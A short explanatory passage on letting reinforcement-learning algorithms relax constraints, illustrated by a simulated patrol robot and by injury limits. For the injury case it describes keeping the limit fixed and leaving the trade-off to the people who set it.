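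For some goals, automatic relaxation works well. Ding and colleagues trained a simulated robot to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third, but the minimums were impossible to meet. With fixed minimums, the robot neglected the third area, while the resilient method relaxed them and divided its time among all three. Missing a patrol target by a few minutes may be acceptable, so the designer can reasonably let the algorithm decide how far to relax it.

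For injuries, engineers can run the same calculation but keep the limit fixed. They learn how far the algorithm would relax the limit and how much reward it would gain. They can take those figures to whoever set the limit, who can decide whether faster deliveries justify the extra collisions.
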